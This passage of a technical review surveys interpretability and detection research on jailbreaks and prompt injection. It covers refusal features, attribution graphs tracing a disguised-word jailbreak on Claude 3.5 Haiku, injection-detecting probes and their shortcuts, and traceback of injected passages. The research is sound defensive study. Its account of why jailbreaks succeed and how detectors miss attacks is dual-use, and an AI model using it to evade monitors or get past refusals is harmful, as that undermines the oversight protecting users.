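When the researchers removed only the active features and left the inactive ones in place, the number of prompts that the model answered, out of 861, fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. This is surprising because removing an inactive feature should have no effect. Their explanation is that removing the active features causes inactive ones to switch on and take over. Removing equal numbers of random active features produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma, so the effect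 depends on which features are removed.

In Llama, however, the dormant features that became active may not be a backup for detecting harm. About three-quarters of them became active on formatting tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that begins the text. Attention heads can't read from later positions, so the marker's activations can't contain any information about the request that follows. The features that became active there must have been responding to the researchers' intervention rather than to harm, though they could still influence refusal because later tokens attend to the marker. The case for a real backup is stronger in Gemma, where the features became active on a wider range of tokens.

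If refusal does have backups, removing one component at a time will understate how much each contributes. Backups also complicate the reverse test, because restoring any one of them might bring refusal back even if the attack had disabled them all. Researchers would need to restore components both one at a time and in groups. Redundancy is consistent with the finding that eight heads can be enough to break refusal. Yin and colleagues' intervention pushed those heads against refusal instead of just turning them off, and a strong opposing signal can outweigh backups that still work.

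The number of backups is hard to determine with this method. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. When they asked people to judge which kinds of harm the features represented, the answers matched the features' measured activity only 13% of the time.

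## Attribution graphs that trace a single jailbreak

An attribution graph maps how a model produced one output token on one prompt. It links the prompt's tokens to the features they activate, those features to later features, and the last features to the output. In 2025, Anthropic used these graphs to trace a jailbreak in its small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Building and testing a graph

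Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a readable stand-in for the model's MLP layers. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this stand-in, called a transcoder, predicts an MLP layer's output from its input and can therefore take that layer's place. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{(\ell)}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{(\ell)}$ are

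$$a^{(\ell)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)} x^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell' \to \ell)}\, a^{(\ell')}$$

JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero, and training penalises both poor predictions and too many active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is still 21.7%.

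Swapping the features in for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They add an error node at each layer and token position to supply the difference between the real MLP output and the features' prediction of it, and they fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The local model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because the error nodes fill in whatever the features missed. An error node has no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

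Fixing the attention weights and the normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them. A feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2 to the next feature's input, and the contributions from all sources sum to the whole input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the nodes that have little influence on the chosen output token. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group those with similar roles by hand.

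The graph describes the replacement model, so anything it suggests about the original model is a hypothesis. To test one, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. Across pairs of features, predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were much less accurate when they spanned many layers.

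### The jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied a prompt that disguised the key word of a dangerous request, so that the model, Haiku, had to reassemble it. Haiku wrote out the word, began to comply, and then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. When someone makes the same request directly, Haiku refuses from the first word, "I".

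In the graph for the direct request, features for the dangerous object combine with the verb to activate features for making that object. These activate features for harmful requests and refusal, which raise the probability of "I".

In the graph for the first word of the jailbroken reply, by contrast, separate groups of features each promoted a piece of the hidden word, and the pieces came together only in the output. Haiku also misspelled the end of the word about 10% of the time, which fits this account. The model seems to have had no internal representation of the whole word before writing it, and so nothing that could trigger a refusal.

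That doesn't explain why Haiku kept going after writing the word. The graphs for the next few tokens showed mostly copying and grammar. They couldn't show why the refusal features stayed weak or inactive, because a graph includes only active features. Lindsey and colleagues searched for such features separately and found two plausible ones at the position of the word, active at about 30% and 10% of their strength on the direct request. They hypothesized that the model had represented both the object and a request for instructions but hadn't yet combined them.

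To test this, they activated a feature for making the object at the position of the word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. The harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to the word in general raised the probability of refusal to only about 6%. This comparison is good evidence for the hypothesis, although the prompt itself produced nothing close to a tenfold activation.

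Haiku made the connection without help when it restated the request in its own words. The features for making the object then rose to about 80% of their strength on the direct request, but the probability of breaking off with "I" was only about 5%. Partway through the sentence, about 30% of continuations turned into a refusal. After the next word, Haiku almost always finished the clause or sentence to keep it grammatical. At that point, features that mark a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to produce "However". Changing the prompt to delay the first sentence break made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, as this explanation predicts.

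Another intervention set the new-sentence features to zero. With attention fixed, this mostly removed "However", and the model refused directly instead. When attention could respond to the change, the model kept complying. The new-sentence features therefore affect refusal largely by changing what the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph leaves out.

Earlier work had found that models struggle to refuse once they have begun a reply. The Haiku case offers a likely reason, which is that signs of harm can be active inside the model mid-sentence but have little effect until the sentence ends. But this case was selected from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

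### A failed version of the attack

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results published a month later, describes a failed jailbreak that disguised the same word more simply. Haiku refused from the first word of its response. The researchers had chosen this prompt as a midpoint between the direct request and the successful jailbreak, and expected to find the same reason for refusal as in the direct request, but in a weaker form.

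The graph contained no features that seemed specific to making the object. Features for the object fed directly into the harmful-request features, and the verb had little influence. If this was right, Haiku should still refuse when the verb was replaced with a harmless one. It did, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked for something dangerous. Haiku answered the same harmless question when it was written plainly or with the disguise from the successful jailbreak. The failed disguise therefore made Haiku more likely to refuse than plain wording did.

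The researchers then traced the word in Haiku's reply that misdescribed the user's question. Once Haiku had begun to say what it would not do, the sentence grammatically needed an action, and the model supplied a dangerous one. When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, the reply named the user's actual, harmless topic. The need to finish a sentence grammatically had kept this mistaken refusal going, as it had the successful jailbreak.

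The graph didn't show why this disguise triggered refusal, because tracing back from the harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. The researchers speculate that the spelling resembles attacks Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature that would confirm this.

The first two graphs suggest that Haiku refuses when it registers a request to *make* the object, but a third prompt on the same topic showed that it also refuses for another reason. A defence built on the first explanation would have monitored features that played no visible part in the third case. An explanation from a single graph needs checking on close variants of the prompt, which is fairly easy because a black-box test is often enough.

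### Zenity Labs' graphs of open models

Anyone can build these graphs for some open-weight models. Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* and *Appendix* report several, built with a separately trained transcoder for each layer. Each graph comes with two scores that Ameisen and colleagues defined. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of direct input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, so it gives partial credit for nodes whose input is only partly explained.

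| Model and prompt | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, injection-style prompt | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Gemma2-2B, successful jailbreak | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, partly successful jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, refused request | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, same request with a phrase added, answered | 0.35 | 0.84 |

In the first graph, 55% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, so it can't be traced to the prompt. The completeness score can still be high because small losses compound. If 13% of the influence goes to error nodes at every step, only $0.87^6$, or about 43%, is left after six steps. For comparison, Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.37 for an example graph built with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for one built with a cross-layer transcoder, with completeness near 0.8 in both. Zenity's replacement score of 0.45 is therefore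 not unusually low, but someone looking for the words that made an attack succeed could still miss more than half of the influence on the output.

Zenity Labs ran into this problem when some graphs had readable features near the prompt and near the output, but no clear connection between them. The features near the output were easier to test. Qwen3-4B gave an evasive answer to the injection-style prompt, which placed a politically sensitive question inside a document. Tripling a group of features labelled "regret" made the model refuse outright, and doubling five features near the document's instruction about how to begin made it comply fully. This example is closer to a jailbreak than to a typical injection, because the user had no competing task and the outcome was whether the model refused.

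The last two rows of the table come from a natural experiment in which a short phrase about formatting turned a refusal into an answer. Zenity Labs attributed the difference between "Certainly" and "I" rather than a single token, to remove features that promote both. On the refused prompt, flipping the sign of one feature that promotes "I" cut that word's probability from 91.8% to 6.2%, and the model complied. Flipping either of two other features alone did nothing, but flipping both made the model comply.

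These results explain how the model produces "I" better than they explain why the phrase mattered. When the experimenters flipped the features for the added formatting, the model still complied. Suppressing a group of features labelled as agreement also turned the refusal into compliance, the opposite of what the label suggests. Either the label is wrong or a change that large disrupts refusal regardless of what the features represent. Changing random features by the same amount would help distinguish these possibilities, but Zenity doesn't report that comparison.

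### Errors, attention and labels

Jailbreaks are a hard case for this method because many of them are unlike ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues show the graph for another disguised request, which Haiku refused, and nearly every node on the disguised words is an error node. A GCG suffix is at least as strange, so nearly every node on it could well be an error node too.

Transcoders have since improved. On Qwen3-8B-Base, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a fixed number of active features move to whichever layers needed them most. This left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the earlier recipe, and both graph scores rose. The middle layers, where researchers often read the refusal direction, remain the hardest to reconstruct. Better reconstruction may also not be enough. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders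 reproduced a model's outputs much less accurately than pruned versions of its own neurons, even where the reconstruction errors were in a similar range.

There has been more progress on attention. A head's attention score, before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, is a product of the vectors at two positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each vector as a sum of features plus a bias and an error term, and multiply out:

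$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j$$

Here $f_i$ are the parts of the vector at the attending position, $g_j$ are the parts at the attended position, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. On a multiple-choice question, heads in Haiku attended to features marking the correct answer, and moving those features to a wrong option changed the reply. The same analysis could test whether Haiku's heads failed to connect the object with the request, but none of the paper's case studies is a jailbreak. The analysis also doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to other positions. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers graphs with readable attention components for Qwen3-1.7B, from a team at Fudan University.

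Labelling still depends on people, who need an hour or two to get the overall picture from a graph when it works. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) generates descriptions of them, but neither can correct for unrepresentative example texts. In the April follow-up, one feature's examples suggested that it concerned making the dangerous object, but Anthropic found that it responded more strongly to a username and a question about slang. Labels for attention heads have the same weakness. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head known for measuring the width of a line of text and found that it also linked the two halves of years and of long words.

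Comparing many graphs could show which explanations generalise, if the comparisons are well chosen. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin et al., 2026) paired 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat with benign prompts. Four attacks succeeded, and success correlated at 0.46 with how much the strongest paths changed. Switching off the three features that emerged most strongly in each successful attack did not restore refusal in any of the four. The features explained very little, since without error nodes the replacement model's predictions were almost unrelated to the original model's. On 500 further pairs, the path measure was always zero because the two prompts concerned unrelated topics and their graphs shared no paths. Pairing each attack with a refused version of the same request would have avoided much of this problem.

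## Internal signals that reveal a prompt injection

Reading attribution graphs is too slow to screen every email or web page that an agent opens. Prompt injection detectors instead reduce the model's internal activity to a single number per prompt. Several look nearly perfect in the papers that introduced them. But when two researchers tested five such signals on the same attacks in 2026, some scores were highest when an attack failed and others when it worked.

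### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector based on the "distraction effect". On an ordinary prompt, certain attention heads at the last token put much of their attention weight on the user's instruction. If the data contain an injected instruction, these heads shift weight from the user's instruction to the injected one.

Let $A_i^{(\ell,h)}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $i$ when it reads from the last token. The detector adds up these weights over the tokens of the user's instruction $I$:

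$$a^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{i \in I} A_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

Most heads don't show the distraction effect, so the researchers had to find those that do. They had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences to serve as harmless data, and they made an attacked copy of each by appending a one-line injection. For every head they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $a$ on the normal prompts ($N$) and the attacked ones ($A$). They kept the head if

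$$\mu_N - k\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\sigma_A, \qquad k = 4$$

Suppose a head gives the instruction an average weight of 0.60 on normal prompts and 0.20 on attacked ones. With standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, the two sides of the inequality are 0.48 and 0.36, so the head passes. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the sides would be 0.36 and 0.44, and the head would fail even though its average weight drops by the same amount.

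On Llama 3 8B, the rule keeps only about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three. These heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on a public set of injections from the company deepset, compared with 0.821 for all the heads together. Raising $k$ to 5 left 0.1% of the heads and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

The focus score is the average of $a$ over the set $H$ of selected heads:

$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(\ell,h)\in H} a^{(\ell,h)}$$

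The detector flags a prompt if its focus score falls below a threshold. Detection needs no additional model run because the model already computes attention weights, although fast implementations of attention often don't expose them.

Because the original score is a sum, it also depends on how much attention a head gives to the first token and the chat template. Later researchers divide attention to the instruction by attention to the instruction and the data together. A head that gives 0.2 to the instruction, 0.1 to the data and 0.7 to the first token then scores 0.67 instead of 0.2. Longer data can still lower either score without containing an attack, because it can attract more attention. Hung and colleagues found only a small effect of length, but *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Attention Tracker flagged almost every clean example in two long-document datasets.

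In 2024 the method's AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on the deepset data, across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The deepset prompts have no separate user instruction, so the researchers supplied the dummy instruction they had used to select the attention heads. When they replaced it with other sentences on a small Qwen model, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979. High scores on these tests are therefore limited evidence of how well the method works on realistic tasks.

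Hung and colleagues also found that attack types with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction. So the score might indicate whether an attack succeeds, as well as whether one is present, but they didn't separate individual attacks into successes and failures.

### Five signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey (2026) did make that separation in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They adapted five methods to two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For Attention Tracker, they used the ratio form with 19 selected heads on Qwen and 12 on Gemma, and reversed the score so that higher means more suspicious.

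PIShield detects prompt injections with a linear probe on the residual stream at the prompt's final token, in whichever layer works best. Zou and colleagues trained it on clean data and on data with instructions inserted. They reasoned that an injection is an instruction, and that a model trained to follow instructions should represent instructions distinctly. In their own tests, the probe flagged 0.5% of clean inputs and missed 1.4% of attacks.

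*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) introduces the role probe. A chat model's input labels each piece of text with a role, such as system, user or tool output. The researchers trained the probe to recover this label from the model's activations, using identical web text under different labels so that the probe could not rely on what the text said. The probe measures which role a piece of text appears to have inside the model.

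In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an exposure probe. It reads the residual stream just before the model replies and predicts whether the latest tool result contains an injection, regardless of whether the model obeys it.

The fifth signal, J-Lens, is based on an Anthropic tool that translates activations into words the model is likely to produce later. Gupta and Tembey looked for words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud", and trained a probe on how strongly these appeared. Their version also uses the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it can't stop a reply before generation starts.

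Each model was tested on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, all laid out as a labelled task followed by labelled external content. Another language model judged each reply twice, and unclear cases were reviewed further. An attack counted as successful only if the reply materially did what the attacker wanted; 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating successful attacks from the benign prompts, and for separating unsuccessful attacks from the same benign prompts.

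| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe were better at detecting successful attacks on both models, while PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting unsuccessful ones. Pooling all the attacks can hide this difference. On Qwen, the pooled AUROC was 0.794 for Attention Tracker and 0.793 for PIShield.

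### An injection that is present and an injection in control

Gupta and Tembey explain the split by what each signal measures. PIShield and J-Lens respond to signs that an attack is present. A blatant injection gives strong signs but is also easy for the model to reject, so the highest-scoring attacks tend to fail. Attention Tracker measures how much the last token draws on untrusted text, which is closer to the step at which an attack would take control.

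In an incident investigation, a high PIShield score is evidence that the prompt contained an injection, but not that the injection caused the model's behavior. A low score is weak evidence that no attack succeeded, since on Qwen the probe was only modestly better than chance at picking out the attacks that worked.

The evidence for this explanation is still correlational. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and unsuccessful attacks may differ in wording, length and type, and they didn't intervene on attention to see whether the attacks stopped working. They also turned some failed attacks into successful ones by appending text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. These strengthened attacks make up 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen and 41% on Gemma. Attention Tracker's gap between successful and unsuccessful attacks is about the same on both models (0.26 and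 0.25), so the appended text probably doesn't explain that gap. The exposure probe's gap grows from 0.06 on Qwen to 0.24 on Gemma, and the appended text could be part of the reason.

The adaptations also limit the comparison. PIShield normally takes only the external data as input, but here it received the whole prompt. The role probe measured how much the untrusted text resembled a system message, whereas Ye and colleagues measured its resemblance to a user message. The exposure probe was trained on long agent sessions but scored single prompts. Explicit labels around the task and the data may also make the boundary between them clearer than it is in a real agent's input. Although some attacks were tuned to succeed against the models, none was tuned to evade the detectors, which would be a much harder test.

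Ye and colleagues found independent evidence that the role signal is related to whether an injection succeeds. They put one fixed command inside 212 different wrappers, hid it in web pages, and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts where the command looked least like user text inside the model, and 70% in the group where it looked most like user text. The command's wording can't explain the difference because it was the same in every attempt. The wrappers could have affected success in other ways, but the relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role that each wrapper claimed.

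*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of whether detecting an attack and predicting its success require different detectors. The researchers computed the share of attention that each head gave to the instruction rather than the data, and trained two linear probes on these shares. The existence probe was trained to separate attacks from clean prompts. The breach probe was trained only on attacks, to separate those that worked from those that didn't. The existence probe detected attacks with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. When its score was used to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC fell to 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

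On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe used about ten heads per task and the breach probe typically used 100 to 300, and their weights were nearly orthogonal. Qin and colleagues infer that noticing an injection and being hijacked by it are separate internal phenomena. Near-orthogonality is weak evidence for this, because the model has more than a thousand heads, and a probe that uses ten of them will be nearly orthogonal to most others. The difference in prediction is more convincing, but the prompts may explain part of it. The probes for each task seem to cover six instruction templates with very different success rates, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the template.

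Two separate probes were also unnecessary. A single probe trained on clean prompts and attacks together reached 0.949, and the choice that mattered was using success as the label.

In this study, Attention Tracker behaved like a presence detector. Its AUROC for detecting attacks was 1.000, and in the sentiment task on Qwen3-8B it flagged every attack that failed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the score inherently measures control. The studies' results probably differ because they used different attacks. Qin and colleagues used a few standard templates, all of which may pull attention away from the instruction, while Gupta and Tembey used a more varied collection that included subtle requests. The score can therefore track presence on one set of attacks and success on another.

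A detector that rejects every prompt containing an injection would refuse work that the model would have done correctly. In that sentiment task, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence under the plainest instruction, and all 500 failed under each of the two most protective instructions. With the plainest instruction, the combined probes rejected 12.4% of the prompts with failed attacks and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the total. A presence detector is still the right tool for an operator who might want a record of failed attempts.

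### Registering an injection and acting on it

A model's internal signals can also reveal an injection that the model follows. Dong and colleagues tested their exposure probe on eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The probe's AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were not in its training data. The researchers then had a language model rewrite injections until they succeeded against two of the models. The probe detected these attacks with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992.

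Gupta and Tembey call this a knowledge–action gap. To study it, they read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in 634 turns that contained an injection the probe had flagged. In 47.0% of the turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action, and in another 30.9% its reasoning never discussed the risk. These percentages are not attack success rates, since an attack can fail even when the model doesn't defend itself.

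"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects, because a probe can extract information from activations that the model never uses. Probes also worked on two base models, which had only been pre-trained, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. A base model may simply represent that a tool result contains something phrased as a command, without representing it as an attack.

Dong and colleagues made each model choose between paired statements about its input at the start of its reasoning. On seven of the eight models, the answers to the best attack-related question predicted exposure with an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.947, so those models could use the information when asked. The statement that best matched the probe varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, it was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. The plain statement that there was a risk of prompt injection never ranked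 first, and on one model it ranked 87th of 128.

On the three models with the lowest attack success rates, the best match was a statement that injected instructions might be influencing the model's next action. The researchers suggest that a model resists better when its signal of exposure is tied to planning that action. But these are also the three largest models in the study, so size could explain both the low attack success rates and the match.

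### Probes that learn shortcuts

A probe can also reach a high AUROC by detecting something other than the attack. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 malicious and benign prompts and trained linear probes on the activations of four models. In the usual test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

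Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe that recognises the source of a prompt gets the label for free. Recognising the source is easy, as another classifier named the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time from sparse autoencoder features. Fomin then checked which features depended on a particular dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

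$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Retention is the fraction of a feature's weight that remains when one dataset is removed, so a feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.1 has a retention of 0.05. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% on Llama and 44% on a Gemma model were shortcuts, though the Llama share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe barely changed its AUROC, apparently because other features carry the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

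Shortcuts also affect attribution directly. Attribution methods commonly explain why a probe flagged a prompt by multiplying each feature's activation by its weight, so the explanation will include any shortcut the probe used. Fomin also multiplies by retention, which changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that moved down had much lower retention than those that moved up, but the formula makes that almost inevitable. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

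Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied shortcuts within a single dataset. They placed injections in 80 recorded web-browsing sessions, held out 20 of the sessions for testing, and trained probes on a model that reads screenshots. For injections shown as a banner on the page, the probe's AUROC was 0.998. They then drew other banners with the same position, font and colours, and tested whether the same probe could distinguish them from the malicious ones.

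| Banner compared with the malicious one | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish an attack from gibberish, so its 0.998 score probably comes mostly from detecting a banner with text on it. The result for harmless instructions is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the probe ignores content. With 20 test sessions, the 95% interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647.

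For injections in the page's text or in tool results, the probes reached AUROCs of only 0.705 and 0.771. A simple classifier reached 1.000 on both using four numbers: the step's position in the session, the session's length, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. That perfect score is partly an artefact, because the last number is zero by construction for every clean prompt, and a real detector would have no clean version to compare. In a fairer comparison with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probes scored the harmless text as more suspicious than the injections in most sessions, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

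More training data may reduce the problem. When Dong and colleagues enlarged the training set for their exposure probe, the gap narrowed between its performance on familiar and unfamiliar attacks, and the probe trained on the largest set reached an AUROC of 0.965 on two other benchmarks. But the probe could still be relying on a shortcut that works on all of these benchmarks, such as detecting that a tool result contains an extra block of text. To rule this out, researchers would need to insert harmless text of exactly the same length at the same point in the tool results.

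## Tracing an injected output or action back to its source

When a detector flags a long prompt, it usually doesn't show which passage caused the problem. Suppose a model answers a question from a hundred retrieved passages and the answer is false. An investigator has the user's instruction $I$, the passages $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and the bad output $O$, and wants to find the few passages that produced it. Researchers call this context traceback. Traceback starts after someone has noticed the bad output, so it can take minutes. More recent methods apply the same idea to an agent's tool calls before the software executes them, and have to work in seconds.

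### ContextCite and TracLLM

Deleting one passage at a time can miss a redundant attack, such as several copies of the same instruction. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes random sets of passages instead. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe it in *TracLLM*, the paper on their own alternative. After each random deletion, the software records the probability that the model would still produce $O$. It then fits a linear model to these records:

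$$p(O \mid I, e) \approx w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is included and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_i$ is the passage's score. The fit penalises non-zero weights, on the assumption that only a few passages matter.

A linear model can only add up separate effects, so redundancy still lowers the scores. Suppose any one of five copies is enough to produce the output, and each passage has an even chance of surviving a deletion. A copy then makes a difference only when the other four are all deleted, which happens one time in 16. Its weight is therefore about 0.06, compared with a Shapley value of 0.2. That is higher than the zero it would get from being deleted alone, but noise or the penalty can easily hide it.

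TracLLM saves computation by splitting the context into groups of passages. It scores each group as a whole, keeps the $K$ best, cuts those in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. With 200 passages and $K=5$, it scores eight groups of 25 in the first round and at most ten groups in each of the five later rounds.

TracLLM combines searches that use three different scores, and gives each passage the highest score it gets in any of them. The first score is the probability of the output when a group of passages is the only context. The second is the drop in probability when the group is removed. The third is a modified Shapley value, estimated by adding groups to the context in 20 random orders. A passage that completes an argument raises the probability only if the other half of the argument is already in the context, so averaging over all the orders would dilute its score.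 TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions.

### AttnTrace

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use the attention weights that the model computes anyway. The paper comes from the same group at Pennsylvania State University. The software feeds the context and the finished output back into the model. For each context token $i$, it averages the attention $a_i$ that the output's tokens give it, over all heads and layers. A passage's score is the average over $R_t$, the five tokens in passage $t$ with the most attention:

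$$s_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in R_t} a_i$$

AttnTrace uses only five tokens from a passage because attention concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops. The AttnTrace paper suggests that the model may use these tokens to gather information about the sentence. AttnTrace ignores the value vectors, so its scores are useful only if the ranking proves accurate in tests.

Repeated instructions are also a problem here. If a head scores five tokens equally, each can receive at most a fifth of its attention. AttnTrace therefore scores 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. A sample contains two of the five copies on average, so each copy can receive up to half the attention.

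### Results on long documents

Both papers use three public collections whose documents average 10,600 to 18,400 words. At five random places in each document, the researchers inserted an instruction to give a false answer. They then cut the text into 100-word passages and had each method return five of them. In a second test, the model answered questions using 50 retrieved passages, and the attacker had planted five passages of false information for each question.

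Precision is the share of returned passages that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that a method returns. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset from each test: MuSiQue for injected instructions and HotpotQA for false information. Precision and recall are equal on HotpotQA.

| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, recall | Seconds | HotpotQA, precision and recall | Seconds |
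|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Deleting one passage | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

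Some inserted instructions span two passages, so a MuSiQue document contains about six malicious passages on average. A method that returns five passages can't have a recall much above 0.82, and AttnTrace nearly reaches that limit.

On MuSiQue, testing each passage on its own did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time, because every copy of the instruction worked by itself. TracLLM's search is more useful when the attack is less redundant. With a single injected instruction, its recall was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for testing passages separately. When two planted passages worked only together, TracLLM's recall was 0.95, compared with 0.14 for separate testing. AttnTrace also handled such pairs, with a recall of 0.98 in 21 seconds.

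The group that developed TracLLM and AttnTrace produced all of these figures, including those for ContextCite. The group ran ContextCite with 500 random deletions instead of the default 64 so that it would use as much computation as TracLLM, and the table shows its running time with 500.

Removing the passages that a method returns tests whether they caused the output. With three injected instructions per document, the attack succeeded on 77% of MuSiQue documents before removal and on 3% after removal of the five passages TracLLM returned. On the other two collections, the rate fell from 96% to 2% and from 88% to 0%. Removing five random passages out of more than a hundred would almost never remove all three injected instructions, so these drops are strong evidence that TracLLM found the cause.

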